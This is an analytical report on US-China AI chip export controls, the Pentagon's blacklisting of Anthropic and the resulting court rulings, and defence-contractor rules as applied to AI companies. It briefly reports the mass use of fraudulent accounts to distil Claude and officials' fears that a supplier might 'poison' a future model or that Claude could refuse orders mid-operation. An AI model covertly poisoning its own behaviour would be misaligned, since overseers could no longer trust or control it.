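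The next arrangement covered the H200, which computes as fast as the H100, has more memory, and has more than six times the H20's TPP. Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. A rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, to qualify, exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American buyers, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and check who will use them, including remotely.

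The testing requirement brings the Taiwanese-made chips through the United States, where the government charges a 25% import tariff before they continue to China. This raises money from the trade without formally taxing an export.

Washington approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. The tariff would bring in $600 million if it applied to that whole sum, but the true amount depends on the value Nvidia declared at the border.

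On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had included none in its sales forecast. Kress gave no reason. American policy still allowed the sales, but Beijing had restricted the imports.

Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter, so either most came from earlier quarters or other sellers, or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is right, Beijing was keeping out as much computing power as seven data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger.

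### The listing that did not happen

In 2025 the interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department did not publish the listings. Two people told Reuters that the administration held back because it did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing (summarised in Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, June 2026).

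In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official did not publish the evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies, one source told Reuters. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the longest gap in more than a decade. These details come from *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report.

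Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated the government's objection that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, described the delay as a positive signal for relations between the two countries.

The delay probably matters more for CXMT than for DeepSeek, which already could not legally buy the best American chips. CXMT could one day supply the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks, and blacklisting CXMT would make it harder for it to buy the American equipment, parts and software it needs to make that memory. By delaying the blacklisting, the administration has therefore helped a possible supplier to Huawei.

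Because of the delay, the list no longer shows which companies American officials consider dangerous, since more than 100 had met the committee's standard without being listed. The delay may still be right. Its supporters could argue that China controls minerals that American arms makers and chip factories cannot quickly replace, so a listing could do more harm than good.

### The distillation dispute

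On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

When American officials raised distillation in talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to the Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne, of Chinese papers and patents. It is standard, in that developers everywhere use it to make small, cheap models from their own large ones, and it is not in itself illegal. The Americans object to distilling a company's models without its permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor,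 and the use of false accounts suggests that the people behind them knew this.

An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Z.AI planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). If the American official is right, other Chinese developers should fall further behind as the safeguards improve. But Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, that month. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design makes it as good as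 models three or four times that size. So a developer can make up for part of the loss with its own engineering.

Export rules are poorly suited to preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, because American companies send those answers to anyone with an account. The Entity List is the obvious way to punish a company for distillation, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had been reported on it as of early December. An Alibaba subsidiary was added after the distillation accusation, but the government's stated reason concerned chips.

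### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

The Commerce Department listed the subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, on 23 November 2026, along with Megaspeed and five other companies in Southeast Asia.

Apex signed a service agreement in January 2024 with Megaspeed, which rented out computing power, and on 18 June paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance, according to corporate records described in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that sum would cover nearly 16,000 chips, about 20 times the new remote-access rule's threshold.

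A person close to Alibaba described the payment as an ordinary deposit, because companies of this kind wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will contest the listing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Megaspeed affiliate, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. If the chips stayed in Johor, Alibaba was renting them, which Washington had not yet clearly banned, but if some went on to China, somebody broke rules that had applied since 2022. The US government has not said publicly which it believes happened.

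American enforcement was slow in either case. Officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The United States added Megaspeed entities to its export blacklist 17 months after that, too late to prevent Nvidia's own deliveries.

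In a more conventional smuggling case, announced in December 2025, the US Justice Department accused a network of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) covers the change in more detail.

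Smuggling gets some chips past the controls, but buyers would not take the risk if they could get equivalent chips legally, so the controls do restrict supply. If enforcement had stopped all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate, China's share of the world's AI compute would have been about 7% instead of 10%.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The controls' effect on hardware is easiest to see at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which is far smaller and less energy-efficient than SpaceX's Colossus 2. An operator free to buy Nvidia's best chips would probably not build a site like this. But the comparison covers only two sites, and Colossus 2 would be larger than most Chinese data centres even without the controls.

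The evidence about models is less clear. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones through four years of controls. Critics take this as proof that the controls failed, but nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done if they could have bought every chip they wanted, and they might have caught up.

The Chinese developer Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later for the same reason.

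A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as good as before. Suppose every Moonshot model is seven months behind the American frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to 13 months just before the next one and averages 10. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 19 and averages 13.

These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not achieve. Still, they are good evidence that the company depends on chips abroad. The rental market also seemed to react. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% in about a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. This is only weak evidence of a reaction, because a new supply of chips could also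 have lowered the price.

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. This is real progress for Huawei, since running requests on Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips for other work. But answering users is easier than training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The December announcement doesn't show that DeepSeek has solved that problem.

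### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters argue that the controls delay China's AI progress, while critics argue that they push China to make its own chips sooner, and both can be right at different times.

In an invented example, China would have 10 units of computing power today with free imports and would double it every year. Export controls cut this to 4 units, but the protected market helps Chinese chipmakers so much that the total grows 2.5-fold a year. After *t* years China has 4 × 2.5<sup>*t*</sup> units with controls and 10 × 2<sup>*t*</sup> without them, so the controls leave it with less computing power for about four years and more after that. If growth under the controls is only 2.2-fold, the crossover comes after nearly ten years. The dispute is about how much faster Chinese chipmakers grow because of the controls, and whether the years before the crossover matter more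 than the years after it.

If the controls mainly slow Chinese AI development, Chinese developers would be short of chips now, delay models when Washington tightens the rules, and buy American chips whenever they can. If the controls mainly help create a rival Chinese chip industry, Chinese chips would take over the home market and then close the gap with Nvidia in quality and quantity.

The first set of predictions has been more accurate so far. Moonshot and Z.AI expect delays. When Washington allowed H200 sales, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips within months, according to AsiaOne, so they had not come to prefer Chinese chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia inside China, as the critics predicted, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in total output by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A large Chinese breakthrough in memory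 would quickly change this outlook.

The H200 episode also weakens the common argument, made by Huang and others, that selling more chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Beijing has recognised the same possibility and limited the imports, although this has hurt its own developers. China was subsidising and protecting its chipmakers before 2022, so it would probably keep replacing American chips even if Washington dropped every control.

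### How China hits back

China's strongest countermeasure is its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced a licensing system that imitated the American one. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export many products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the products' value.

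Within a month Trump and Xi had agreed to suspend both measures. China also agreed to issue general licences for American customers and their suppliers to buy rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which in effect lifted some controls dating from 2023, according to Squire Patton Boggs. By threatening supplies, China had got an American export control suspended. Fear of a repeat probably also helps explain why DeepSeek stayed off the Entity List.

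Beijing has also acted against individual American companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, a memory chip maker. In September 2025 Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, and in October they opened an investigation of Qualcomm. After the November truce, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. The timing suggests that Beijing uses such cases partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

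The Chinese government's pressure on domestic buyers costs Nvidia more than a fine would. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the chip. In 2026 Beijing limited H200 imports. Both steps protect Huawei's sales but leave Chinese developers with less computing power than American law would allow.

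China also limits what its AI companies may sell to foreigners. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Manus, which makes AI agents, had already moved from China to Singapore, so Chinese founders seeking foreign money can't rely on relocating to avoid those rules. The US Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025.

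## Powers the US government holds over its own AI companies

The US government can bar an American AI company from government business, and it may also be able to order one to work for it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both in the same meeting. It chose to exclude the company, and two courts have since disagreed on whether that was lawful.

Like any customer, the Pentagon needs no special power to stop buying from a company. Exclusion also bars other contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon, and it labels the company a security risk.

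### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Two laws let officials exclude a technology supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, fearing that a globalised technology industry would leave military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Agencies have rarely used it, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Two rulings in the Anthropic dispute describe the laws in detail: the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit appeals court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

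| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
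| Warning to the supplier | None | Notice and a chance to reply beforehand, or afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Reach over other contractors | Their work on national security systems | Their work for the agency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Both laws require officials to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the defence secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Congress probably left out a requirement to warn the supplier because it had foreign spies and terrorists in mind. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted in March 2026 that the government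 had never applied the label to an American company.

The difference in wording matters for AI. Suppose a company openly sells the Pentagon a drone that will not fly over certain countries. It is hard to call the company an adversary subverting a military system, but easier to call it a person manipulating how a product works.

Neither law lets the government control a contractor's other business. If an aircraft maker puts Claude into mission-planning software for the Pentagon and also uses it to answer questions from airlines, an exclusion can cover only the military software. Justice Department lawyers read section 3252 even more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national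 security system. The Pentagon could forbid that use, but not through the section 3252 designation.

Section 3252 also bars court review when officials limit what they disclose about a decision. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, and the government in any case filed its whole record in open court. Challenges under Section 4713 can be filed only in the D.C. Circuit, so a company that the Pentagon excludes under both laws has to sue twice.

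### The Defense Production Act

To compel a company, the government would probably turn to the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, with seven parts, or titles. Four lapsed in 1953, including one that let the president requisition property. Three remain:

- Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make the company accept those orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
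- Title III lets the government expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy.
- Title VII contains supporting powers, including one to demand information from industry. In October 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic concerned compulsory supply, which falls under Title I. The legal difficulty depends on what the Pentagon orders.

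If the government ordered more of a model that Anthropic already supplies and required Anthropic to fill the order ahead of its commercial customers, that would be an ordinary use of Title I of the Defense Production Act, much like an order for steel plate.

An order for the same model without Anthropic's restrictions is harder to defend. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always contained these restrictions, so the company could argue that they are part of its regular terms. The government could reply that the rule covers terms such as price and payment, and doesn't let a supplier decide how an army uses what it buys.

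An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests would be harder still. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic would have to train a new model because it cannot update a finished one like ordinary software. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had not sold before. But General Motors was already preparing to build them and did not fight the order in court.

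The Act's penalty for wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier AI company, so the government would have to rely on a court order or the threat of prosecuting individuals.

It is uncertain whether Title I is in force in early December 2026. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and the 2018 renewal extended them only to 30 September 2025. Any order under Title I now would need a later extension that is still in effect, and the House bill to renew the Act has no effect until it becomes law. A few provisions are permanent, including those on foreign takeovers and on voluntary agreements between companies. Neither court in the Anthropic case had to decide how far the Act reaches, because the Pentagon never issued an order under it.

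### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for "any lawful use" of Claude and Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December to 4 March the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. The emails were polite, according to Lin's order.

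Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against democratic governments' abuse of AI. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about the model being insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

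Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation in another post. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred every military supplier, even a caterer at an army base, from using Claude for any part of its business.

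Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon relied on both laws and applied the designation to all of Anthropic's affiliates and products. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told it to write the ban into every contract with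 a defence company.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. The company said the case mattered to every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked both directives and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For the next five months, the section 4713 exclusion applied to Anthropic but the section 3252 designation did not. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that too, according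 to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

### The August ruling: unlawful retaliation

On 27 August Lin ruled that the two directives and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

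Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company negotiated in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if the company had said nothing publicly. Lin pointed to another of the government's arguments, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. She reasoned that if this was the real fear, signing would not have spared Anthropic the blacklisting. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the refusal may be what made officials distrust the company. The timing supports Lin's conclusion more strongly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which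 it received a Top Secret clearance, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the section as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic does not have the access to do this, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but it did not dispute that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the argument that officials could not trust Anthropic.

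The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth declared that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. His letters to Congress left out the required explanation. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin ruled that the Constitution entitled Anthropic, as an American company with substantial federal business, to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

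The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The company lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had made no final decision. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic, although he never withdrew the ban.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, agreed that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

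### The September ruling: a lawful exclusion

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. At the May hearing they had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

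The majority was mainly concerned with whether the military could count on Claude to do what it asked. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin had given little weight to the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved only the commercial version of Claude.

The courts also differed over an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier, which reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the blacklisting, that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left officials unsure that the model would work as they needed.

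On the constitutional claims, the majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

The decision could affect other AI developers, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. If restrictions a company openly builds into its product can support a finding of supply-chain risk, officials could make a similar case against any of these developers after a dispute. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Lawyers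 at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That would go further than the law requires, but a cautious contractor may find it simpler than keeping its military and civilian work apart.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That argument would support the majority, so the summary probably omits a "not". If so, she disagreed with her colleagues on the central question of what the law covers, as well as on the result.

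### Essential supplier or security threat

Lin saw a contradiction in the Pentagon's position, because on 24 February Hegseth was prepared to treat Anthropic either as essential to national security or as a danger to it. The government's later conduct was also inconsistent. Michael was still negotiating after the designation, and in April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use.

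How serious the contradiction is depends on what officials feared. If they believed Anthropic would poison its next model, it would have been strange to use the Defense Production Act to make a suspected saboteur keep supplying the military, and hard to justify keeping Claude on military systems for six more months.

If the Pentagon feared only that Claude would refuse an order at a bad moment, it could consistently see Claude's supplier as both essential and a threat. Similarly, a hospital with a single unreliable generator has a problem because it needs the generator. The hospital can repair or replace it, and the Pentagon could try to remove Claude's restrictions or stop depending on Claude.

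The D.C. Circuit relies mostly on this second fear, which is a plausible reason to keep Claude out of military systems. But Trump also banned the model from civilian agencies, and Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The fear cannot explain those measures, which look much more like punishment.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws, and neither has authority over the other. Lin could not review the section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit did not review Trump's government-wide ban or the section 3252 designation. The looser definition in section 4713 also makes it easier to accept that an open restriction creates a supply-chain risk.

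Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their other business. The aircraft maker in the earlier example could keep using Claude to answer airlines but would have to remove it from the mission-planning software.

The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. The same officials issued both designations in the same week after the same quarrel, yet Lin found that they were punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to a refused contract term. Lin had more evidence of punishment because the directives were part of her case. But it would be odd if the officials had acted from different motives under the two laws.

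On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. These cases only modestly support the prediction, because full-court rehearings are rare. If the judges agree, they would normally set aside the September judgment while they reconsider the case.

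In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which has since been issued. Any appeal of the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagree on the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

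## What being a defence contractor involves, and how far AI companies already fit

A company takes on the obligations of a defence contractor contract by contract, not through a single legal status. Which obligations apply depends on what it sells and whether the work is classified, so a submarine builder accepts nearly all of them and a supplier of office chairs only a few. Frontier AI companies have accepted some of the security rules but have mostly avoided the rules on costs, because they developed their products with private money and sell versions of them to the Pentagon.

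### Clearances for the company and its staff

A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a facility clearance, because the company cannot apply for its own, according to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The company must be organised and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager and two security officers need personal clearances, and the security officers must normally be US citizens. Government inspectors review the company regularly, sometimes without notice, and the company must inspect itself at least once a year.

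The government also vets each employee who needs access to classified information. This can take six months to a year, and sometimes longer, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. A company may request only the clearances its contracts need, so it can't build a reserve of cleared researchers. Non-citizens can get limited access in rare cases, when they have urgently needed skills and no suitable American is available. That access never includes Top Secret or intelligence information.

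The limit on non-citizens matters a great deal to AI developers. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved H-1B visas, temporary visas for skilled workers, for 219 people at Anthropic between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Any who still work there and have not become citizens cannot do Top Secret work. Neither can permanent residents, who are not included in that figure.

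Staff without security clearances can still work on Claude, because Anthropic develops its models as commercial products and gives the military a copy. Only staff who handle classified information need clearances. That would change if the government classified the model itself. Suppose 1,000 people at a company work on a new model, 300 of them are not citizens, and 50 support its use on classified networks. Today the company needs about 50 clearances. If officials classified the weights and training methods as Top Secret, everyone on the project would need one, and the 300 non-citizens would have to leave. Congress did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1946, when it made information about their design secret from the moment anyone produced it.

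### Foreign owners and foreign income

A company under foreign control or influence cannot get a clearance until it has limited that influence. The measures become stricter as the foreign owner's power increases:

- If the owner has no right to a board seat, the company's board can pass a resolution that keeps the owner away from classified information.
- If the owner has a right to a seat but does not control the company, the board needs at least one cleared US citizen from outside the company.
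- If the owner controls the company, it can keep a minority of the seats under a special security agreement.
- In the strictest arrangement, cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the foreign owner's shares.

These rules should not be a major obstacle for Anthropic, although its investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will elect a majority of the board. A foreign fund that buys shares on the stock market will therefore gain little power. But anyone with direct or indirect authority over a cleared company's management must also get a clearance or be formally excluded from classified matters. This may apply to the trustees.

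Foreign income is a more awkward problem, because officials can treat it as a form of influence and ask a company to reduce or replace it. An AI company with subscribers around the world would have to give up part of its main business to comply, while a shipyard that sells only to the US Navy has no foreign income to lose.

In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending the ownership checks to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that this could affect 37,740 companies, a rough figure based on assumed numbers of bidders and subcontractors. Commercial products would be exempt unless a senior official found a security risk from sensitive data or systems. An AI model that reads military documents would be an obvious candidate for such a finding.

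### Fixed prices and cost-plus payment

Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps whatever it saves and pays for any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's permitted costs and adds a fee. Officials use cost-plus mainly for work whose cost is hard to predict, such as a new type of bomber.

Suppose the Pentagon orders a military AI model that both sides expect to cost $100 million. The company's profit depends on the contract and the actual cost:

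| Contract | Profit if the model costs $90 million | Profit if it costs $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $110 million | $20 million | Loss of $40 million |
| Cost-plus with a fixed fee of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost-plus with a $10 million fee, adjusted by 20% of any saving or overrun | $12 million | $0 |

With a fixed fee, the company gains nothing by saving money, and overspending may earn it a larger fee on the next contract. The two sides base the fee partly on the expected cost, and for research the law caps it at 15% of that cost. If the first model cost $150 million, the company can argue that the second will too and ask for a fee of $15 million. Congress has banned contracts that pay a percentage of the actual cost, because the fee would rise with every dollar the company wasted.

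Cost-plus can still be the better choice. A company that accepts a fixed price for something nobody has built may charge heavily for the risk or cut back on testing when the money runs short.

It suits general-purpose models badly, because most of their cost is shared between customers. Suppose Anthropic spends $1 billion on training a model that it sells to everyone. The company's Pentagon award was worth at most 0.15% of its recent sales, so if the cost were split in proportion to sales, the Pentagon would pay at most about $1.5 million. If the Pentagon wanted a separate model trained from scratch, it might have to pay the whole $1 billion.

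### Audits

Because cost-plus contractors have a reason to charge too much, Pentagon auditors check their accounts. A company with large cost-plus contracts has to follow government accounting standards, record which project each employee worked on, and leave costs such as lobbying and alcohol out of its bills.

The limit on pay would be a particular problem for AI companies. A contractor can charge the government only about $650,000 a year for any one employee, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Without an exception, a company that pays a leading researcher $5 million a year would have to cover more than $4 million itself.

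The government usually skips these audits when it buys a commercial product at a market price. An AI company can therefore sell subscriptions to the Pentagon without showing the government its accounts, but it would probably need a new accounting system before it could take a large cost-plus contract.

### Rights in data and software

The Pentagon's rights in a piece of software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use, change and share the software as it likes. If both sides paid, it can usually do so only for government purposes, which include giving the software to another contractor to improve. If the company developed a commercial product at its own expense, the government normally gets the same kind of licence as other customers.

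The Pentagon wants broader rights because it has had trouble with vendor lock-in, or dependence on a supplier it cannot easily replace. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by Congress's audit office, which found that the armed forces lacked the technical data they needed to change how they maintained several weapons, including the F-22 fighter. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its officials avoid the same problem with AI. The Pentagon wants to be able to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the original developer.

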